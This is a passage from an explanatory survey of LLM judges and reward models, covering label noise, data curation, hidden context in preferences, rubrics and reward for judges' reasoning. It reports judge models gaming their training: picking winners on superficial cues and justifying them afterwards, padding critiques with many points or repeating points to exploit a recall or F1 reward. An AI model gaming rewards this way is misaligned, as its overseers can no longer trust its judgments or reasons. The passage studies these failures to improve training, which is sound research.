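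Pace and colleagues used PaLM 2 to label pairs and a model from a different family, GPT-4, to grade the final answers. They still noted that PaLM-labelled data might have scored well under GPT-4 because of a bias in the evaluation. Shen and colleagues' main experiment is at greater risk of such bias because PaLM 2-L generated the preference data and Gemini-Pro, another Google model, graded the results. They first trained the grader on each dataset's original labels, which should help where those labels came from people. But UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, so the grader was trained on GPT-4's preferences on top of any it shared with PaLM 2-L. Neither study set out to measure how much a relationship between labeller and grader inflates scores.

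### Whether curation fixes it

Liu and colleagues offer the best evidence that developers can clean up a large collection of doubtful labels. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, many labelled by language models, from public sources and kept 26 million to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar reward models.

The process starts with a "gold" set of answer pairs labeled by people. For each pair, a language model drafts a description of the task, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for choosing between the two answers. Human annotators check and edit this draft, then choose the better answer. They must use a search engine when facts matter and have code run when its correctness is in question. They may consult language models but may not simply adopt a model's choice.

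A reward model then takes a test on the gold set, and its mistakes determine what to label next. For each gold pair, the process retrieves similar pairs from the unverified pool: eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and

$$\lceil 8(1-p)\rceil$$

if it got it right with confidence *p*. At a confidence of 0.9 that is a single pair. Several language models label the retrieved pairs by majority, with similar human-verified examples in front of them. Liu and colleagues went through this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

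The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through an automatic stage. One rule kept a pair only if its original label agreed with a reward model trained purely on the gold set, and also with either the language models or the best current reward model. This still filters by agreement, but the gold-set model is arguably independent because its training labels came from human checks.

In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their small initial set and saw no improvement. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for their 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

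They also tested the parts of the process separately in the first of the eight rounds. When language models filtered the pairs without human guidance, the average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points over unguided filtering.

A further experiment varied what the annotators had to work with. The score started at 71.0 and rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 with the drafted qualities and guidelines, and by 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Most of the benefit came from checking the answers. Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points before curation, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. A person who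 glances at two answers and picks one seems to add about as little as an unguided language model.

This changes how the Arena votes should be read, since they are close to the bare condition. It also makes human effort hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues report that fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results, and that the long wait for annotations was one reason they could not repeat the whole process for every comparison. They used language models from 2025 or earlier, and cost kept them from using the strongest reasoning models of the time at scale. A newer model with a search engine and a code interpreter might do much of the checking itself, and in domains where a program can verify the answer, no judge is needed.

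Liu and colleagues also swapped the winner and the loser in discarded pairs, and adding these pairs improved the reward models at every stage. The noise formula allows for this, since (1 − 2*e*)² is the same for an error rate of 70% as for one of 30%. Labels that are wrong more often than right are therefore informative once they are swapped. However, Liu and colleagues did not check the swapped pairs by hand, and they describe the improvement as a purely empirical finding.

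The curated data reduced style bias most in the largest models. When the wrong answer had the better style, the 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 lost only 8.5 points on RM-Bench, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data lost almost 24, much like its predecessors. Clean labels evidently don't prevent a small model from relying on style.

The gold set is also biased. The annotators worked from qualities and guidelines that a language model had drafted, and although they could edit these drafts, people tend to be influenced by a draft they are correcting. Liu and colleagues concede that their procedure makes labels more consistent by telling annotators what to look for, and that it may miss the preferences of minorities. The 3,000 trusted votes that Driss and colleagues used to set their weights have the same limitation. If those votes were biased, the method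 would treat the bias as a sign of quality and give more weight to every training example that shared it.

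## What a preference label leaves unsaid

A judge can learn the wrong lesson from a correct label. In the ocean pair, the label records that "Dolphin and shark" is the better answer, but not why. The labeller may have counted the animals, preferred short answers in general, or pictured someone filling in a quiz. If the judge learns from this label that shorter is better, it will misjudge answers to prompts that need a full explanation. Cleaning the data would not prevent this, because the label is correct.

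A preference label is *underspecified* when it omits the criterion behind the choice, the context in which someone wanted the answer, or the person whose standard applied. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better answer to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. They note that two people typically agree on only about 65% of such comparisons. Gemini's 68% agreement with the Arena voters looks less poor next to that figure, although it comes from different data.

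### Misjudging the context and misjudging the answers

Pitis and colleagues split judging into two steps. The judge first settles on a context and then decides which answer is better in it. Let *c* be the true context and *ĉ* the one the judge assumes. Let Δ be the true difference in value between the two answers, and Δ̂ the judge's estimate of it. Then

$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|\;\le\;\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

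The first term on the right is the error the judge would make even with the correct context. The second is how much a wrong assumption about the context changes its estimate.

Their example is the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", with one scientific answer and one that begins with an imagined flashlight. Suppose the user is five years old and the flashlight answer is better by 2 points, so that Δ is −2. A judge given the user's age would estimate −1.5. Without the age, it estimates +1, as if the user were a student. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from misjudging the answers and 2.5 from misjudging the context. More labels on five-year-olds' prompts would not remove the 2.5-point error unless the labels also recorded the user's age.

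A more detailed context makes the responses easier to judge but is harder to find. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is the flashlight one". That would leave nothing to judge, but finding the context would be as hard as the original problem.

Pitis and colleagues tested the second step alone by having GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the preference reverses with the context. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, the other covers the economics of the food industry, and each has a criterion under which it should be preferred. Because every pair appears under both criteria, a judge that ignores the criteria scores 50%. In a blind check of 100 samples from each version of the dataset, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

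When the prompt stated the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90.1% of the time and a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters did so 86.7% of the time. Fine-tuning the reward model on a separate part of the dataset raised its accuracy to 98.5%. When the context instead described the user's situation and the judge had to infer the criterion, accuracy fell to 74.8% for GPT-4 Turbo and 96.2% for the fine-tuned model.

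These pairs are designed to be easy once the criterion is known. The judges did much worse when the context contradicted their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues told them to rate bad answers higher, then tested them on Arena votes. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with 72% of these votes, so a complete reversal would have lowered its agreement to about 28%, but it fell only to 39.3%. Llama 3 8B Instruct's agreement barely changed, from 72.7% to 69.8%. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but a developer who adds context to a judge's prompt should still check that the verdicts change.

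The first step, finding the context, is harder to improve. Arena votes don't record what the voter wanted, so Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. This raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, though some of the weaker judges gained several points. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the voter had picked, accuracy reached 90.9%. This method isn't usable in practice, since the "context" may simply restate the vote. But the result suggests that most votes make sense under some standard, and that this standard often can't be inferred from the prompt.

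Knowing who made the label may help more than guessing. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would. Without a profile, their model matched 52.8% of these choices on average. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred each profile from that user's past choices, the match rose to 63.7% with two choices and 76.2% with 32. With the true profile, it was 80.3%. Real people are less consistent than invented profiles, so the gains would presumably be smaller. They are also possible only if the dataset records who made each choice.

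### Sixty raters against forty

Most datasets pool labels from all annotators. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels combines the hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others.

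Take three answers to the question about the sky. A is a technical account with an equation, B is a plain paragraph, and C is the flashlight comparison. Suppose 60% of raters know some physics and rank A over B over C. The other 40% cannot follow A, and rank B over C over A. Each rater applies a sensible standard without a single mistake. The pooled labels then look like this:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
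|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both rivals by majority vote, but B has the highest average, because every rater puts it above C.

At the lowest point of a scalar model's Bradley-Terry loss, a small change in any answer's score *r* makes no difference, and setting the derivative for answer *i* to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}$$

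where *p_ij* is the share of raters who prefer *i* to *j*. The model's predicted wins for each answer must add up to its actual wins. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins in total, so the scores must come out in the same order as the averages in the table.

Solving the equations with A's score fixed at 0 gives about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer B to A. As a check, the predicted rates at which A beats B (42%) and C (78%) add up to 120%, as do the two 60% figures in A's row.

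A pairwise judge that learns the same labels perfectly picks A over B with 60% probability, because it doesn't have to fit all three comparisons with three scores. Two judges can therefore learn from identical, error-free labels and disagree about which answer is best.

Converting the pairwise verdicts into rewards can bring back the scalar model's ranking. Mahan and colleagues define an answer's reward as the log-odds that it beats a fixed reference answer. With B as the reference, A earns log 1.5, or about 0.41, and B earns zero, so training favours A. With C as the reference, A again earns 0.41, but B beats C every time, so its reward has no upper limit. Even if the judge gives B only a 99% chance, B earns 4.6. Training then favours B because the developer chose C as the reference, perhaps for convenience.

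The theorem assumes unlimited labels, every pair compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score. Many datasets have only two answers per prompt, so we should expect scores that tend toward Borda scores but don't match them exactly. The ranking in the example also depends on which answers are included. Without C, the scalar model would put A first, 60 to 40.

B could still be the right choice, since no rater puts it last and 40% put A last. Whether A or B does more good depends on how much each group gains or loses, and comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including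 it would then add an average of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of the labels would go against it. A scalar model and a pairwise judge would both learn to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

A Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% in the sky example falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A, their real favourite, would come first.

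In a widely used dataset from Anthropic, the hidden context is the instruction that raters followed. They chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a reward model trained on all of them isn't given the instruction for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so neither half of the data could replace the full dataset.

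The proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where the two instructions conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range (the score at its first percentile) cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Caution is a reasonable response to disagreement about a harmful answer. It doesn't help with the sky question, because a wide range shows that people differ without showing which group the current user belongs to.

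### How much disagreement is about standards

All this matters less if most disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight or a tie.

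Zhang and colleagues then coded samples of these disagreements by hand, often giving a case more than one cause. They cited length in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Overall, they attribute more than 75% of the disagreements to taste or to underspecified prompts.

That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. The samples were small, the coders agreed only moderately, and they had to infer each annotator's reasons from the answers. An annotator who chose the shorter answer may prefer brevity, or may not have finished reading the longer one. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be too much to treat as random noise.

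*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the noise view holds only if annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. This is plausible where one answer is clearly better, and pooling the labels then recovers the signal. In unfamiliar cases, people may form a preference on the spot that may not carry over to the next context. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that when a prompt has several valid readings, the way developers combine labels determines which readings the model learns. Most pairs in both of Zhang and colleagues' datasets showed no marked conflict, so pooling seems a fair default, though in a sizeable minority of cases it hides a choice between valid readings.

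LLM labellers do badly on the minority of pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues gave a standard LLM judge the option of a tie. On MultiPref, it named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed about. The judge did slightly better on HelpSteer2, where the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, but when annotators there had strong opposing preferences, it named a winner as often as on agreed pairs.

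The judge also tends to favor one side on divisive pairs. When one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On ambiguous prompts, the judge scored answers that covered several interpretations at 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant. If human annotators split evenly over such a pair, their labels would train a reward model on both preferences. A language model that picks the same side each time removes that disagreement from the data, and the finished labels don't show that it existed.

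A reward model can learn to flag divisive pairs if it trains on every annotator's label instead of only the majority label. Zhang and colleagues built a version that outputs a range of scores, as in the work above. It ranked a divisive MultiPref pair as more divisive than an agreed one 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 50% for guessing. It picked winners as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model. Its divisiveness ranking is too weak to rely on for any single pair, but it could help developers choose which pairs to send to people.

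### Writing the standard down

A rubric deals with the missing criterion directly by stating it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, describe a preference as a weighted sum of verdicts on separate criteria, with weights that no one has recorded:

$$R(x,y_a,y_b)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat R(x,y_a,y_b,c_i)$$

In the ocean pair, one criterion favours the exact count and another favours detail. The label gives only the sign of the total.

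Liang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write up to nine criteria for each pair of answers and combined the verdicts. This improved accuracy over a single criterion, by 11.63% on reasoning tasks. Training the model on its own successful judgments then made it worse, which they attribute to errors that build up over a long critique. They got better results by training it to start with the criteria on which the two answers' scores differ most. But those may not be the criteria the user cares about.

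With a full rubric, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program adds up the results. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual case for this approach: each prompt can have its own criteria, people can see how a score was reached, and several benchmarks report good correlation with human judgments. Experts can write the criteria, but most training sets are too large for that, so a language model usually does it. The model may work from the prompt alone, the prompt and some sample answers, or pairs of answers with preference labels. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria derived from labelled pairs can inherit the labels' biases. If the preferred answers tend to be long, for example, a model asked what they have in common may well list thoroughness.

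*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) starts from unlabelled sample answers. A language model reads the prompt and eight answers and proposes about seven criteria. If more than two of the eight answers satisfy a criterion, it is too coarse to separate them, and the model writes two narrower ones. Filters remove criteria that overlap with or contradict others, or that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, with about 20 criteria on average.

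Their theory explains why overlap matters. Suppose all *m* criteria are equally informative, with an average lean μ towards the better answer, a noise variance σ², and a correlation ρ between any two criteria's errors. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the number of independent criteria that would be equivalent to the rubric. If ρ is 0.2, seven criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 4.2, and adding more never brings the total above 5. Shen, Qiu and colleagues therefore choose weights that stop a cluster of similar criteria from counting several times. The bound also assumes that one answer is truly better and that every criterion tends to favour it.

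The table gives their results with GPT-4o as both the rubric writer and the judge. JudgeBench consists of pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and the second column is based on about 10,200 human votes from Arena.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
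| Refined and weighted | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The large JudgeBench gain is limited evidence about underspecified preferences, because the better answer in those pairs is mostly determined by correctness. The gain also depended on the sample answers, half of which came from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. With samples from GPT-4o alone, the refined rubric reached 62.3%. On the Arena votes, which are closer to the open-ended case, the judge did worse with either simpler kind of rubric than with none, while the refined kind added 6.6 points, or 4.0 with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge. On a different set of Arena votes, the scalar model of Liu and colleagues reached 77.3% without any stated criteria, so a rubric may not be the best way to predict voters' choices.

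Shen, Qiu and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards, training two small policies on 4,000 prompts from real users. On BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B rose from 77.9% to 82.8%, compared with 78.5% when an LLM judge gave the reward without a rubric. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.0% to 71.1%, while training with the judge alone made it slightly worse. On difficult medical conversations, scored against criteria written by physicians, Qwen3-4B improved from 55.9% to 61.7% and Llama from 37.1% to 49.3%. These are useful gains from a small training set, but both tests score answers against written criteria, which may favour a policy trained to satisfy checklists.

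### Whose criteria

One objection to rubrics is that someone still has to choose the criteria, which the preference label leaves out. Having a language model write the rubric only shifts that choice to the model.

One of Shen, Qiu and colleagues' examples supports the objection. A user wants an email selling website speed services to online shops, as short as possible and focused on the money the client will make. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on unnecessary technical detail. The refined rubric has 30 criteria, but no word limit, only a vague criterion about concise language. Others call for an analogy, a case study, statistics, an outline of the process and the specific technologies used. An email that met most of these would be long and technical, roughly the opposite of what the user asked for.

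The filter based on a stronger model may contribute to such results, because it assumes the stronger model's answer is better. Shen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail where people prefer brevity, caution or a refusal, and recommend turning the filter off in those domains. Zhang and colleagues found annotators divided on much the same subjects.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that on 1,147 hard pairs, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%, and that more computation did not close the gap. It also reports that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's, as one would expect if each model supplied its own standard.

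*RubricBench* (2026) rates 17.9% of the model-written criteria as largely unnecessary, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. When a prompt asks for something impossible, such as code that will "handle all cases", human rubrics put feasibility and honesty first, whereas the model's rubrics focus on form. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had chosen. Progress since then has been modest. *Rubricon* (2026), published in October, reports an average correlation of 0.428 with human rubrics, 9% better than the method of Shen, Qiu and colleagues. On human preferences, it beats the next-best method by half a point.

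The objection is therefore right that the choice moves into the criteria, but this makes the choice easier to inspect and correct. Anyone who reads the 30 criteria can see that the word limit is missing and put it back, whereas no one can look at 100,000 labels and see that they favour long emails. A judge is also fairly good at applying a criterion once it has one, as the pineapple essays showed. A rubric written by a person would also favour either the 60% or the 40% on the sky question, unless it specified which kind of user it was for.

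This advantage depends on someone reading the criteria. At 20 per prompt, the 4,000 training prompts above would need about 80,000, and no one is likely to check them all. *Open Rubric System* proposes a compromise in which a single "meta-rubric" states the general principles, and a model derives specific criteria from it for each pair as it judges. The meta-rubric is short enough for people to read and debate. The derived criteria still need spot checks, preferably on prompts like the email, where the user has said exactly what they want and a reader can quickly tell whether the criteria cover it.

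## Correct verdicts reached for unsound reasons

Good criteria help only if the judge applies them. In one critique of the ocean pair, the judge might count the animals, find that B names three, and pick A. In another, it might pick A for being clear and engaging. Outcome-only reward gives both critiques a 1, so training makes both kinds of critique more likely.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a judge reasons soundly on a share *s* of pairs, which always leads it to the labelled answer, and tosses a coin on the rest. Half of the coin tosses also land on the labelled answer. The share of its rewarded verdicts that rest on a coin toss is then

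$$\frac{(1-s)/2}{s+(1-s)/2}=\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

If *s* is 0.6, the judge is right on 80% of pairs, and 25% of its rewards go to critiques unrelated to the verdict.

Open-ended mathematics problems hardly have this weakness. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a model picks one at random whenever it is stuck, guesses make up less than 0.1% of its rewarded answers at the same *s*. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* draws this contrast between mathematics and pairwise judging, and notes that developers usually remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from mathematics training data or rewrite them as open questions. A comparison of two answers, however, always has two possible verdicts. Asking the judge for the best of four answers would cut the share of guesses from 25% to 14%, but someone would have to label the best of four.

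Wrong labels increase the share of rewarded critiques that are unsound, because sound critiques lose rewards while guesses are still rewarded half the time. If 32% of labels are wrong, which was the rate at which Gemini disagreed with the Arena voters, that share rises from 25% to 33%.

Random guessing would do little lasting harm, since lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out over many pairs. Superficial cues that predict the correct verdict better than chance are more harmful. A judge that always picked the longer answer, for example, would match nearly 60% of the Arena votes without checking anything. Rewarding only the final verdict reinforces this habit wherever the judge has no better basis for choosing. Running each comparison twice with the answers swapped reveals random guessing but not a preference for length, because the longer answer wins in both orders.

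### How often it happens

*Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduces the method RM-NLHF, measured the problem on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and wrote their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one, and the judge's critique counted as flawed if the two had too little in common. In one illustration, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both answers factually correct and picks A for its structure, while the human picks A because B contains historical errors.

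The table gives the results for three judges, including the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The last column, which is not in the paper, follows from the other two if they describe the same pairs and every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique. The team found the second condition to be almost always true.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Flawed critiques among correct verdicts | Verdict accuracy when the critique was flawed |
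|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.10% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.62% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 44.24% | 45% |

When these judges missed the human's reasons, their verdicts were right about half the time, which fits the coin-toss model fairly well. The same team found that correct answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, very rarely came with invalid solutions.

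The reliability of these rates depends on the detector, which the team checked against 49 hand-labelled critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the soundness of a critique on its own, it agreed with the hand label in 36 cases. When it compared the critique's main points with those of the human critique, it agreed in 45. GPT-5 mini improved from 24 to 42 with the same change. Language models evidently need the human's reasons for comparison to tell a sound critique from one that is merely plausible.

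Forty-five out of 49 is 92%, but with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. An 8% error rate is also large compared with a measured rate of 26%. If every error went in the same direction, the real figure for Gemini could be 18% or 34%. Gemini was also assessing its own critiques in that row. The detector flags any critique that misses the human's reasons, including sound critiques based on something the human didn't mention.

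Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built a finer measure from the same dataset. They had GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points and drop the vague ones, and they kept pairs with three to seven points. Nineteen models then judged the pairs and listed their top five reasons, which another language model matched one to one with the human points. The resulting score, *rationale consistency*, is the average share of human points that a judge recovers:

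$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}$$

where |*H_k*| is the number of human points for pair *k* and *S_k* is the total match score, with partial matches counting in part. Even the best models scored only about 0.4.

One example compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, on a request for ads of at most 100 characters for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress". Both models picked B, as the human did. o3 identified three of the human's four points: A's ads exceeded 100 characters, A's ads left out the name "Tips", and B's ads left out the idea of playing in advance. o3-mini identified none of the four. It praised B's emoji and labels, and credited B with describing its ads as under 100 characters without checking that they were. The prompt doesn't make clear that "Tips" is a product name, so one of the human's points is debatable. Across the whole test, the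 two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

The scores barely changed when a different model did the matching, so the measure is at least repeatable. But a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one person's points a second person would recover. For a separate test on creative writing, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 pairs and kept only the 207 on which they agreed. The realistic ceiling is therefore well below 1, and the differences between judges are more informative than their absolute scores.

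### What outcome-only training does to the critiques

A judge with poor critiques might simply need more training. With outcome-only reward, though, more training seems to make the critiques worse.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, who developed the criterion-by-criterion method STEP-GRM, tested a judge on HelpSteer3 before and after outcome-only reinforcement learning. Its verdict accuracy rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%, and the overlap between its criteria and those in the human feedback fell from 30.18% to 27.43%.

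*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), another paper with the same first author, found a larger decline. Outcome-only training raised verdict accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of reference evidence the judge recovered fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. In the experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing.

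These three results agree in direction, but they are less independent than they look because all of them use HelpSteer3 and Qwen3 models, and the two Chen papers share most of their training data.

Outcome-only training also changed the wording of the critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues had a language model tag each reason for common flaws. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.76% before training to 61.97% afterward, a pattern consistent with choosing a winner first and justifying the choice later. Reasons that pointed to a specific passage became less common, while general remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed, became more common. The RM-NLHF team counted 1,633 distinct adjectives and verbs in its judges' critiques after outcome-only training, compared with 4,436 when training also rewarded agreement with human critiques.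 The outcome-only judge used "comprehensive" and "clear" especially often.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers usually reserve that term for a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. These results can be explained without a hidden goal, because careful checking earns no more reward than a shortcut that leads to the same verdict.

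A judge's reasons matter even though only its verdict enters the policy's reward. Verdict accuracy rose in these experiments, but cues work only as long as the answers resemble those in the training data. In the experiments of Chen, Huang and colleagues, outcome-only training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer often has the more attractive style, from 73.5% to 71.8%.

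### Rewarding the reasons

All the remedies add a reward for the critique but differ in how they combine it with the reward for the verdict. In an example with eight critiques of one pair, three pick the labelled answer for sound reasons, three pick it for unsound reasons, and two pick the other answer. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so the advantages are as follows.

| Reward | Right verdict, sound reasons | Right verdict, unsound reasons | Wrong verdict |
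|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Verdict plus a bonus of 1 for sound reasons | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Verdict multiplied by soundness | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The bonus makes critiques that reach correct verdicts for unsound reasons slightly less likely, while multiplication treats them the same as wrong ones. Both methods also let the judge learn from differences between its critiques when all eight verdicts are right, whereas outcome-only reward provides no learning signal in that case.

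RM-NLHF uses the bonus. For a critique with verdict *v* and label *v\**, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the format is invalid}\\ 0 & \text{if } v\neq v^{\star}\\ 1+\lambda R_{\mathrm{process}} & \text{if } v=v^{\star}\end{cases}$$

with λ between 0 and 1. To set R_process, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points of the judge's critique and of the human one and computes their F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that match (precision) with the share of the human's points that the judge found (recall). R_process is 1 if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human's only point about the ocean pair is that B names three animals. A critique with that point and one other has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67, so it earns the bonus. A critique that buries the point among three others scores 0.4 and doesn't.

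The team first tried recall alone as the reward, but the judge learned to write a great many points, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. The team then switched to F1, which could also be exploited. Late in long training runs, the judge began to repeat the same point, and the team had to instruct GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by the reward for the reasons. The reward for the reasons depends on their order, so a judge gains by putting the important ones first. If the human made two points and the judge matches them with its first and third reasons, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. With its second and third reasons, it is 0.58. When they dropped the verdict reward, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own critiques. *R-Align* (2026) gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label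 and a second model finds its reasoning consistent with a reference judgment, and 0 otherwise.

### Predicting the reward where no one wrote reasons

Most preference datasets contain only labels. The RM-NLHF team trained on 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 had human critiques. They tried rewarding reasons on those pairs and verdicts alone on the rest, but this did worse throughout than outcome-only reward. They attributed the result to conflicting signals.

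Their answer is an auxiliary model, MetaRM, which reads the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward *R* that the critique would have earned if a human critique existed. It has the same architecture as the judge, with a final layer that outputs one number. Before reinforcement learning begins, the judge writes eight critiques for each pair with a human critique, GPT-5 mini scores them, and MetaRM learns to reproduce the scores. On pairs without a human critique, the judge then earns

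$$R'=1+\max(0,\hat R_{\mathrm{meta}}-1)$$

for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one. MetaRM can therefore add to the reward for a right verdict but can't cancel it.

As the judge trains, its critiques become less like those MetaRM learned from, and a MetaRM with fixed weights slowly lost accuracy. The team therefore updates MetaRM at every step, first training it on the judge's newest critiques of the human-annotated pairs and then using it to score the judge's critiques of the other pairs. In a smaller experiment with two base models, updating raised average accuracy by 0.6 and 0.8 points over a fixed MetaRM. Updating too aggressively did more harm than good.

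### Checking one criterion at a time

In STEP-GRM, the reward for reasons comes from the probe, a small model that judges one criterion at a time without seeing the verdict. It writes a sentence or two of evidence before each finding. On the ocean pair, an outcome-only judge that has picked A might mark "gives exactly two names", "names live in the ocean" and "offers useful detail" all for A. The probe would probably mark the first for A, the second as a tie and the third for B.

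Chen, Zhao and colleagues freeze the probe so that it and the judge can't drift towards a shared error. This seems to conflict with the MetaRM results, since MetaRM got worse when frozen. The difference is probably that MetaRM assesses the judge's prose, which changes throughout training, while the probe compares two fixed answers and only has to interpret a criterion. New kinds of criteria could still cause it to make errors, and their 500-step run may have been too short to show this.

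Agreement with the probe doesn't show that a criterion matters. A judge could collect the whole reward by writing easy criteria on which the answers obviously tie. STEP-GRM's second addition, a reference rubric that the judge sees only in training, is meant to prevent this. After the judge has written an evaluation, the same model rereads it with the reference rubric in its prompt. For each token *z_t*, the method computes

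$$\Delta_t=\log\pi(z_t\mid\text{with rubric})-\log\pi(z_t\mid\text{without rubric})$$

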